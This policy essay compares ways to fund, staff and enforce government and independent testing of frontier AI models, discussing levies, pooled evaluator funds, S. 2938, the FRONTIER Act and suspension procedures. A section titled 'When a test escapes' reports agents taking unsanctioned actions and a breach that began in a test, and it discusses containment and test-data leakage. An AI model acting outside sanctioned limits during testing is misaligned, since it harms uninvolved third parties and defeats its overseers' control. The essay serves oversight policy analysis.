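A levy on revenue would burden Wren the least, whereas one based on releases would take 1.5% of its sales. Revenue from the levy would also grow with sales without a vote. If sales double, a 0.1% levy brings in $200 million. But sales are a poor measure of how much testing a developer's models need. A company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own offices would owe nothing for it, and a company that put AI into its search engine could argue for years about which revenue came from the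 model. A slump in sales would also cut the body's budget even if the models remained just as capable.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover a system only if training used more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from offering the system to others in the previous year. The Act would therefore miss every new model in its first year, when testing matters most. The thresholds would still be a convenient way to decide who pays a levy. At a rate of 0.1%, an operator with $500 million in revenue from the system would owe $500,000.

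Charging by training operations would cover unreleased models, and a government that already uses a compute threshold has to count the operations anyway. It would also reward developers for getting more out of each operation, and perhaps for shifting computation from training to answering. The price per operation would need constant adjustment. If the industry's training compute quadrupled in a year, a fixed price would quadruple the levy, whether or not testing needed four times the money. Setting the budget first and then dividing it, as the PCAOB does and as the table assumes, avoids this problem.

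The number of releases is the measure closest to the body's actual workload. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because Osprey could combine ten small releases into three large ones, or call a new model an update. If the law exempted updates from both payment and testing, the levy would make testing worse by encouraging Osprey to label new models as updates.

Revenue is probably the best basis for the fees that cover the body's fixed costs, with a separate charge when a particular model causes unusual work. Similarly, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo and pay for a review by an outside "skilled person", as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

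### A pooled fund for outside evaluators

A levy that pays the body's own staff does not affect the evaluators developers hire themselves. Kalkar and colleagues compare those evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies rated risky mortgage securities as very safe, and investors believed them.

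Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for verification without choosing who does it. Under their plan, the law would require a developer such as Corvid to pay an evaluation fee in advance to a fund administrator. The administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators but would have its own governance, in which neither developers nor evaluators would take part. The fee would depend on the expected work, including the number of model families, the changes to them and the complexity of the assessment, with a sliding scale for smaller firms.

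When Corvid 5 needed a test, evaluators would submit plans. The administrator would first check each evaluator's expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. Corvid could object that the chosen evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick another. The fund would then pay in stages, as the evaluator finished collecting data, handed over evidence that others could inspect and delivered its final assessment. It would pay the same amount whatever the result and however many faults the evaluator found.

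The fund would have five accounts. One would pay for the main tests, and another would be a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block spending from the reserve. The other three would cover public reporting, administration, and shared methods together with grants for new evaluators. The reserve is the cleverest part, because annual budgets tend to leave no money for unexpected tests. But Kalkar and colleagues don't propose a rate, a total or a division among the accounts, so nobody can yet tell how many repeated tests the reserve would pay for.

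The proposal cites the PCAOB as a model for collecting the money, and it is a good one. But it is not a precedent for distributing the money, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The closest American attempt was a board that would have assigned rating agencies to certain securities. The Senate voted for it 64 to 35 in May 2010, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea instead, and the SEC never adopted it.

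Better evidence comes from India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Ordinarily, each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. These auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy.

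Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The result is strong because plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the pooled payment contributed by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and they are harder to arrange for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about which test of a model is right, in which case a check would reveal their disagreement rather than a false report.

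Under a pooled fund, evaluators depend on the administrator for work instead of the developer. That is mostly an improvement, since the administrator has no model to sell. But the administrator would still have favourites, and an evaluator who wanted the next contract might avoid methods it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee whose members serve fixed terms assign the evaluators, taking into account the quality of their past work. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and could therefore also underfund it.

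*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal that could start without a law. Participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund, run by an independent body, for evaluators who work inside the laboratories and have the power to stop certain actions. The independent body would judge whether each laboratory had given a proper public account of who can stop a dangerous decision, but would not test models itself. A levy on participating laboratories and large investors would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20%.

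The cap would keep the body from depending on any single payer. In the revenue example, Corvid provides 70% of the budget and could do a lot of damage by leaving. But under a 20% cap, the body would need at least five contributors. Corvid, Osprey and Wren could together provide at most $60 million of the $100 million, and investors would have to provide the rest. Since the arrangement is a contract, a laboratory could also leave it, most likely when the evaluators were about to stop something expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and think lasting oversight will need a statute.

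They would also have funders commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement. A testing body would need something similar, because it must hire staff and buy computing before the first levy comes in. At $100 million a year, that would be $200 million. Developers could pay it in advance if the law made them, but Congress would more likely have to appropriate at least some of it. In that case, the testing body could not start without the kind of vote that the House Science Committee postponed in June.

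## How the body gets access and who runs the tests

A body with a secure budget still needs models to test and people to test them. A law could require developers to give their models to a government laboratory or to let outside evaluators licensed by the government test them. Members of Congress have introduced bills of both kinds.

### Testing by the government

The clearest proposal for government testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's size. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress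 approved it.

Suppose that Corvid 5, the hypothetical model, is above the threshold. Corvid's duties would begin when it took steps to start training the model. It would have to join the programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Refusing would cost Corvid at least $1 million a day. That is less than eight minutes of its $70 billion annual revenue, but Corvid would also lose the right to deploy the model until it complied.

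Under the bill, Corvid may deploy the model as long as it takes part in the programme and answers the department's requests. It could apparently release Corvid 5 before the department had finished testing it, and a bad result would not block the release. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the ban would not stop Corvid from using an untested model in its own offices.

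The department would choose the test methods, which would have to be at least as tough as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange for independent testers from outside government to run classified tests.

At the end of testing, Corvid would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found. Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and an update every year until the programme ended after seven years. The bill does not require the department to publish any of this. The programme would have strong testing authority, but the bill authorizes no money for it, so the department would have to pay for staff and computers from its existing budget unless Congress provided more.

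### Who holds the weights

With a copy of the weights, government testers could train away Corvid 5's refusals, study its internal workings and run it as often as their budget allowed, all without Corvid watching. If Corvid hosted the test on its own servers, it could see the questions. Those questions might then end up in the training data for its next model, even by accident, and the next test would measure very little.

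However, every copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, and no company could cut off a thief's access to the model. The Energy Department guards secrets at its nuclear weapons laboratories, which is an argument for putting the programme there. But S. 2938 contains no rules on how the department should store the weights or who would be liable if they leaked. The department would also need enough chips to run a frontier model for long periods, and probably some help from Corvid's engineers, because a model can perform badly without the software its developer built around it.

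The weights could stay with Corvid for many tests. The testers could work through a secure connection or in a locked room on Corvid's premises, under a rule that Corvid may not read their logs. Experiments that change the model would require the testers to trust Corvid more, since its staff might have to set them up.

Any of these arrangements can lead to a dispute about how much access the testers need. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator write down its question, its methods and the access it requires before testing starts. A supervising body would then check that the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act works in much the same way for researchers who want data from online platforms.

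Arbitration takes time, and a test with a 30-day limit has little time to spare. Kalkar and colleagues offer a useful way to counter stalling by treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. If Corvid withheld its incident logs, the report would record what the evaluator could not assess and why, so Corvid would gain much less by withholding them. This works best when somebody acts on the report.

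### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would give most of the work to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private or non-profit evaluators that the Commerce Department would license. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan had not released her rewrite by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), so the July text is still the best guide to how the system would work.

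That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size as well as by model. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" frontier developer has also, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Wren, the smallest of the invented developers, earns $2 billion a year, so its three-year revenue of $6 billion would pass the higher test. But if it had spent only $4 billion on AI in that time, it would count as large rather than very large.

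The difference matters because only very large developers need an IVO. Accounts of the bill differ on how often the assessments would happen. Kalkar and colleagues say they would happen every six months, but apply them in one place to large developers and in another to very large ones. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no interval. The confusion may come from the sponsors' June draft, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, required all large developers to be audited every six months.

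Under the July text, an IVO decides how often to report on a very large developer, but it must report at least every six months. It must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information invalidates an earlier clean finding. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or a major change to a model. A large developer below the top tier needs only an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan, and the auditor doesn't need a licence.

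Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO could ask Corvid for unredacted documents, records, systems and interviews with staff. S. 2938 does not list interviews, although staff could tell an evaluator things that a test of the model would miss, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. But the FRONTIER Act's access rules don't mention the model's weights, so an IVO would have to argue that they were "reasonably necessary" to its work.

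Corvid could impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but they would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO would describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The report would go to Corvid and the department at the same time, so Corvid could not edit it first. Within 30 days, Corvid would publish a version with sensitive passages blacked out and explain why it had removed them. If a federal or state official thought Corvid had removed too much, the department would review the redactions and could read the original.

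An IVO would assess even the models that Corvid used only internally. This is an important advantage over a ban on deployment, because the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model. Lau and colleagues add that Trahan's rewrite would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, work that would happen almost entirely inside the developer.

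But the FRONTIER Act mostly provides for checks on the company, whereas S. 2938 provides for tests of the model. An IVO judges whether Corvid's safety plan, management and precautions are adequate, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it to test Corvid 5 before release. If the IVO reported in March and Corvid released the model in May, the next regular report might not come until September.

The system would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of August. If the department issued its first licence in December 2027, Corvid would have until December 2028 to engage an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029.

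### Who sets the method and who picks the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, each organization seeking a licence would submit a plan of its tests and methods. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could approve the plan only after finding every part adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments.

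The campaign group Fathom (2026) praised the bill for licensing competing evaluators instead of writing one test method into law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests. It says that nobody yet knows how to tell when a system has been tested enough, and that licensing would draw investment and talent into working that out.

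This is a good reason to let several groups try different methods, but it doesn't support a small public body. The licensing office in the Commerce Department would have to decide whether each plan was adequate, even if nobody knows how much testing is enough, and its staff would need to know roughly as much about testing as the applicants did.

The IVO's judgement would be only partly technical, because the bill defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two evaluators could agree that Corvid 5 had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster but disagree about whether its benefits to medicine justified that risk. S. 2938 gives the testers the easier job of collecting data on how likely various incidents are, and leaves the weighing to Congress.

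The July text also lets the developer choose its IVO, so Corvid could shop around for the least demanding one, as banks did with credit rating agencies. An IVO could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be badly protected, which would limit the problem, but the penalty might come years after the IVO won the contract.

A proposal from November 2026 would let the government assign the evaluator instead. This would largely stop developers from shopping around, and adding a pooled fund could take the payment out of their control too. But the government would need good information about each IVO's skills and conflicts of interest, and it might assign lenient evaluators to companies it liked. If the power to assign were optional, a busy or friendly department might never use it, and developers would keep choosing their own evaluators.

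### Whether outsiders can do the work

Gottheimer doubts that outside testers have the clearances and capacity to test covered models, MeriTalk reported. He would have developers give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again after a major change, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

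The point about clearances is strongest for weapons. To test whether a model can help somebody design a nuclear device, the tester needs to know whether its answers are right, and the right answers are secret. But private contractors with cleared staff already run the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, and an IVO could also obtain clearances from the government, though probably not quickly. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organization. Many other tests, including whether safeguards hold or whether a model deceives its operators, can be done mostly without classified information.

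More generally, according to Kalkar and colleagues, qualified evaluators are scarce, and many of them work for developers as staff or contractors. Many also share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, so they may share blind spots. But a government laboratory would recruit from the same pool, usually at lower salaries, and CAISI is already struggling to do so. Gottheimer's argument is therefore better evidence that testers are scarce than that the government has them.

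A legal requirement to hire evaluators would give firms a reason to train more of them. This might take a while because evaluators would have few customers: the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would probably include fewer than a dozen companies. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

Splitting the tests between the public body and IVOs would use scarce people better than giving them all to either one. The body could run the classified tests, while IVOs did the routine ones under its supervision. It could also repeat a sample of the IVOs' tests, which would help its staff judge the IVOs' plans. That is difficult for people who do no testing themselves.

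### What three states compel

States have moved faster than Congress on outside evaluators, but the laws that three of them passed in 2026 compel much less than their descriptions suggest. Kalkar and colleagues summarize them as follows:

| Law | What it compels | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organizations that want to act as IVOs must obtain a state designation by 2028 | Getting an evaluation |
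| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Getting an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing for developers; the state can choose up to five IVOs for a pilot | Taking part, which can give a company supporting evidence in a civil case |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an annual outside audit on catastrophic risk from 2028 | Choosing the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent |

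Only Illinois requires developers to submit to outside scrutiny. However, it doesn't license the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so developers have a lot of freedom to decide who counts as competent. California has a system for approving evaluators, but no developer has to use it. A developer could close both gaps by hiring a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires this. None of the four laws gives a state's own staff the right to test a model.

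Connecticut's pilot gives companies an incentive to seek verification instead of requiring it. A company that expects lawsuits may well want a verification it can show to a court, but one that expects to fail has good reason to stay away. The pilot will therefore probably attract the more careful firms.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators inside their laboratories. The evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before deployment, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If the companies keep that promise, evaluators could get better access than most of the bills would give them. An evaluator who works in the building for months could follow a model through training, learn about systems that outsiders don't know exist and ask an engineer what went wrong. This would largely resolve the usual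 complaint that testers have only a few days with a model.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer chooses the evaluators and can end their access when it likes. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions had already arisen over what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic has since worked with Accenture, a consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture has plenty of staff, but it earns much of its money by helping companies adopt technology, so it may not want to quarrel with a leading supplier of it.

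The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors full time at American reactors, but it employs them itself, decides where they go and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff there. A legislature could turn the developers' offer into a similar arrangement by letting the testing body appoint the embedded evaluators and publish what they find. Until then, the evaluators' access depends on the developers' goodwill, as UK AISI's early access does.

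Anthropic seems willing to accept some mandatory outside review. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review each covered developer and its models regularly. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audits.

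### When a test escapes

Whoever runs the tests has to stop the model from harming anyone during them. UK AISI is one of the most experienced public testers, and its agents still took the nineteen unsanctioned actions it reported in July, so a new body should expect similar accidents.

They are hard to prevent because a realistic test gives an agent some freedom. Many tasks require it to download software or look things up online, and testers often want a version of the model without its usual refusals. The safest approach is to cut the internet connection and build copies of everything the agent might need, as AISI did with its simulated corporate network. That takes skilled staff and a lot of time, and the copies always leave something out. It is cheaper to leave the connection open, filter it and watch the agent, but an agent can issue thousands of commands overnight, so the tester also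 needs software that can stop a run automatically. Both approaches use money that could have paid for more tests.

After the Hugging Face breach, which also began in a test, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment rules to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As introduced, the bill requires a developer to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, but places no equivalent duty on an IVO that loses control of one.

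If an agent attacks an outside computer during a test, the computer's owner has not agreed to the test. Hacking laws mostly punish deliberate intrusion, so a tester whose agent breaks in by accident probably faces less risk from prosecution than from a lawsuit for damages. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk, with the same high thresholds for casualties and damage as in the June draft. But it would apparently not protect an IVO whose agent wiped a small firm's database, even though an accident of that size is more likely than a catastrophe.

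Compulsory testing makes it harder to decide who should pay for damage caused by a test. Suppose the Energy Department obliged Corvid to hand over Corvid 5, removed the model's refusals and let it attack a hospital's network during a test. Corvid could fairly argue that it would never have released that version. The hospital would have to claim against the government, which has legal defenses that a private company lacks. S. 2938 contains no rule on compensation. A law could make the testing body pay for the damage from a reserve, but the body would then need a larger budget.

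## What a test result can set in motion

Suppose the testers finish with Corvid 5 in early May and find that, with its refusals removed, the model took over a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. Depending on the law, that result could lead to anything from a private email to an order to take the model offline.

| Consequence | Who decides about the model | What the government has to show | What the developer can do if it disagrees |
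|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer | Nothing | Ignore it |
| Publication | The developer | Nothing | Reply in public |
| Recommendation that must be answered | The developer | Nothing | Explain its refusal |
| Corrective order | A regulator | Usually a broken rule or a serious risk | Go to court |
| Release gate | The reviewer, unless it misses its deadline | Varies; the developer may have to prove safety instead | Varies, and the model usually stays off the market meanwhile |
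| Temporary suspension | A senior official | An urgent danger | Ask for a hearing, then go to court |

### Advice, publication and answers

The voluntary reviews under the June executive order mostly lead to private advice. The order puts all federal testing under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, so customers would probably not learn what the testers found. Rep. Gottheimer complained the same day that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

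Keeping test results private can be useful, though. A developer will probably show testers more if it trusts them to keep quiet, and a detailed public account of the attack on the simulated network could help somebody repeat it on a real one.

Publication adds pressure from customers and legislators. It is quick because the tester doesn't have to convince a judge first, but that also makes it hard on the developer if the finding is wrong. Giving Corvid a week to read a draft and reply, without the power to veto the report, would catch obvious mistakes.

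A legislature can go further and require the developer to respond. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would do this when licensed evaluators (IVOs) assess the largest developers. If Corvid received a report on 1 March that recommended fixes, it would have until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would give its opinion of that response within seven days. By 31 March Corvid would have to send the Commerce Department a report that included the opinion. Corvid could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for skipping these steps, but the steps themselves would not require it to adopt any particular fix.

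Corvid would apparently not have to publish its answer, or the IVO's opinion of that answer, alongside the redacted report. The public could therefore read the criticism without learning whether Corvid had dealt with it.

OpenAI proposed a version with more disclosure in June 2026. Khan (2026) reprints and annotates OpenAI's framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the office had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer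 could release the model without penalty.

Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan considers it workable for most of the framework, because a developer that ignored a warning would risk its reputation and perhaps face liability for severe harm. But neither the loss of reputation nor the liability would undo an attack with a biological weapon.

### Corrective orders

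A corrective order takes the decision away from the developer but can leave the product on the market while the developer fixes the fault. The European Commission can already issue such an order to address a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can challenge the order in the EU's courts.

Trahan's November outline for a rewritten FRONTIER Act also includes corrective orders. The standard of proof and the route of appeal, which matter most to a developer, depend on the unreleased full text.

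Such orders would fill a gap in the July bill, which offers little between a mild recommendation and a drastic emergency order. Suppose an IVO found that Corvid's monitoring would miss a slow theft of the model's weights. Corvid could answer every letter on time without fixing the fault, and the government might hesitate to use an emergency power over it. An order to repair the monitoring within 60 days would suit the problem better than either.

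### The release gate in the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer introduced his bill for NSA reviews, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. The NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

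To release a model on 1 June, Corvid would have to submit it by 2 May, or by 2 April to allow for an extension. If the NSA recommended on 25 May that Corvid restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers, Corvid would generally have to make that change before the release.

MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions neither a standard of proof nor an appeal. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and might add both. If it didn't, Corvid might have to sue under general administrative law, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A lawsuit would probably also take longer than making the change the NSA wanted, so Corvid would usually comply even if it thought the agency was wrong.

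Default release lets Corvid release its model if the NSA misses its deadline. This protects companies from an agency that blocks a model by never finishing its review, but it also gives Corvid a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. The rules could counter this by counting the deadline from when the NSA has everything it needs, much as the FDA counts its deadline for an entirely new drug from the end of a filing period.

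Anthropic proposed stricter controls on deployment eight days after OpenAI published its framework. According to Khan, the proposal resembles the Federal Aviation Administration's system and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. The power to reverse a deployment is important because testers may discover a fault only after release.

### Whether a gate works without capacity

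Khan's main objection to OpenAI's framework is that it binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with reviews, so the busier CAISI is, the more models they can release unreviewed. Khan expects that, with a budget of $100 million a year, CAISI would find expert staff and classified computing systems harder to afford than raw computing power.

The objection is right about the deadline, but it applies even more strongly to Gottheimer's bill than to OpenAI's framework. If an evaluation is late under Gottheimer's bill, the government loses its power to insist on a fix. Under OpenAI's plan, the public loses only a report and some advice, because CAISI could not have stopped the release anyway. OpenAI also partly answers Khan, since testing would become compulsory only once CAISI was ready. That deals with a slow start, but not with staff who leave later or a year with twice as many releases.

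Khan suggests matching the budget to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension would help in a busy month, but not if the office permanently lacks capacity. If an office can finish three reviews a month and four models arrive, the backlog grows by one model a month. After three months, the backlog is a full month's work, so a 30-day extension for a newly submitted model would run out before its review began. Gottheimer's bill already includes such an extension, but the developer can still release the model by default when it ends.

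Default release also gives managers of an overstretched office a reason to run shallow tests in order to meet every deadline. Counting late reviews would therefore understate the problem Khan describes.

### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 amounted to a suspension. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

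The FRONTIER Act would provide a fixed procedure instead. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be narrow, for example barring only one group of customers from using Corvid 5. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on Corvid 5's outputs, so Corvid could not avoid it by renaming the model.

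"Imminent" is a weaker condition in the bill than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a certain size. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read them more narrowly.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would normally have to give Corvid notice, a chance to fix the fault and a chance to be heard, but could act at once if the danger left no time. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June:

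1. Corvid has until 11 June to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
2. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 16 July. If the secretary decides the hearing early, it lapses seven days after that decision.
3. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that the risk exists. A final order issued on 15 July would last 90 days, until 13 October. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding each time.
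4. Corvid can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court there. The judge may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Meanwhile the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Corvid might therefore wait about six weeks to see a judge. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would conduct its earlier hearing. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". However, the secretary could not keep a model offline by issuing one provisional order after another, because a second order against the same conduct would need materially different facts. Corvid could also apply to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

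Violating an order could cost Corvid $10 million a day, about 5% of its daily revenue. Anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry the company's executives more.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable. An administration might try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign nationals, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

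### Blocking a safe model or passing a dangerous one

A test will often leave some doubt. The official who has to act on it can mistakenly block a safe model, which deprives the developer of sales and the public of a useful product, or pass a dangerous one, which may lead to deaths.

Let B be the cost of blocking a safe model, D the cost of passing a dangerous one, and p the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. Passing the model then has an expected cost of pD, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

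p > B / (B + D)

If D is 19 times B, the official should block the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. A law that required proof that the model was more likely dangerous than safe would raise the threshold to 50%, which makes sense only if blocking a safe model is as harmful as allowing a dangerous one.

The burden of proof determines what happens when a test is inconclusive. In an invented example, 20 of 200 models are dangerous. Testing correctly flags 12 of the 20, is inconclusive about 6 and wrongly clears 2. Of the 180 safe models, it clears 140, is inconclusive about 36 and wrongly flags 4. The last four rows of the table show what happens if the office finishes only half of its reviews on time and the late half has the same mix of models.

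| Reviews on time | Who must prove the case | If a review is late | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Government must show danger | – | 8 | 4 |
| All | Developer must show safety | – | 2 | 40 |
| Half | Government must show danger | Developer may release | 14 | 2 |
| Half | Developer must show safety | Developer may release | 11 | 20 |
| Half | Government must show danger | Model waits | 4 | 92 |
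| Half | Developer must show safety | Model waits | 1 | 110 |

When every review is on time, moving the burden to the developer stops six more dangerous models and blocks 36 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than blocking six safe models.

If models are released by default when reviews are late, delays can cancel the gain from making developers prove safety. When developers have to prove safety but half the reviews are late, 11 dangerous models get through, compared with 8 when the government has to prove danger but is always on time. On these numbers, requiring developers to prove safety does worse than that punctual alternative whenever more than a third of reviews are late. Legislators who want fewer dangerous releases might therefore do better to pay for punctual testing than to shift the burden of proof to developers.

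Holding a model back until the office decides stops a much larger number of dangerous releases, but it delays many safe models and gives the office little reason to hurry. The delay is temporary, while a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders favour the developer, because they put the burden on the government and lapse unless the secretary acts again. Gottheimer's bill seems to favour the NSA once it has made a recommendation, but the developer if the recommendation is late. That combination could also block safe models, because a reviewer who is still unsure on the last day might make a strict recommendation on little evidence rather than lose all control over the release.

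### Separating the tester from the official who decides

Under Gottheimer's bill, the agency that tests a model also decides what the developer must change. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must instead refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, but can then issue an order without the under secretary's agreement.

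This division can protect the testers because they report what a model does and somebody else answers for the consequences. If six successful attacks automatically took Corvid 5 offline, a nervous tester might look for reasons to doubt the sixth, and a tester who wanted the model stopped might count a doubtful one. The division would also give Corvid's lobbyists less reason to press the laboratory, because it could not give them what they wanted.

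The official benefits from a technical record from people who did not make the decision. A secretary who suspended Corvid 5 could rely on that record in court. If the secretary instead left the model running because hospitals depended on it, he or she could give that reason openly, without asking the testers to soften their findings.

The FRONTIER Act secures only part of this protection. The secretary appoints the under secretary, so the main adviser depends on the person being advised. The secretary must also support any final order with a written finding and send it to Congress within three days, but doesn't have to explain doing nothing after an IVO's warning. The required reports to Congress cover the orders issued but not the warnings that led to no order. An official who wanted to avoid criticism would therefore find it easier to pass a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Congress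 could correct this by requiring the secretary to give a short written answer to every referral.

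## Who controls a body that holds both powers

An official who decides how to act on a test result can put pressure on the people who ran the test. A combined body would be more vulnerable to this than an ordinary laboratory, because whoever controlled it would hold both the money for tests and the right to demand a model. Pressure could also come from inside the body if it had a second job that bad test results made harder. American government testers, including those at the agency that later became NIST, have faced both kinds of pressure.

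### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project from the Army. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and gave the commission the added jobs of encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. The commission also paid for much of the industry's research and helped utilities build their first plants.

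These jobs came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, about thirty miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers warned that there was not yet enough evidence that it could run safely on that site. The commission kept the warning private and granted a conditional permit two months later. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found out, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish its advisers' reports on proposed reactors.

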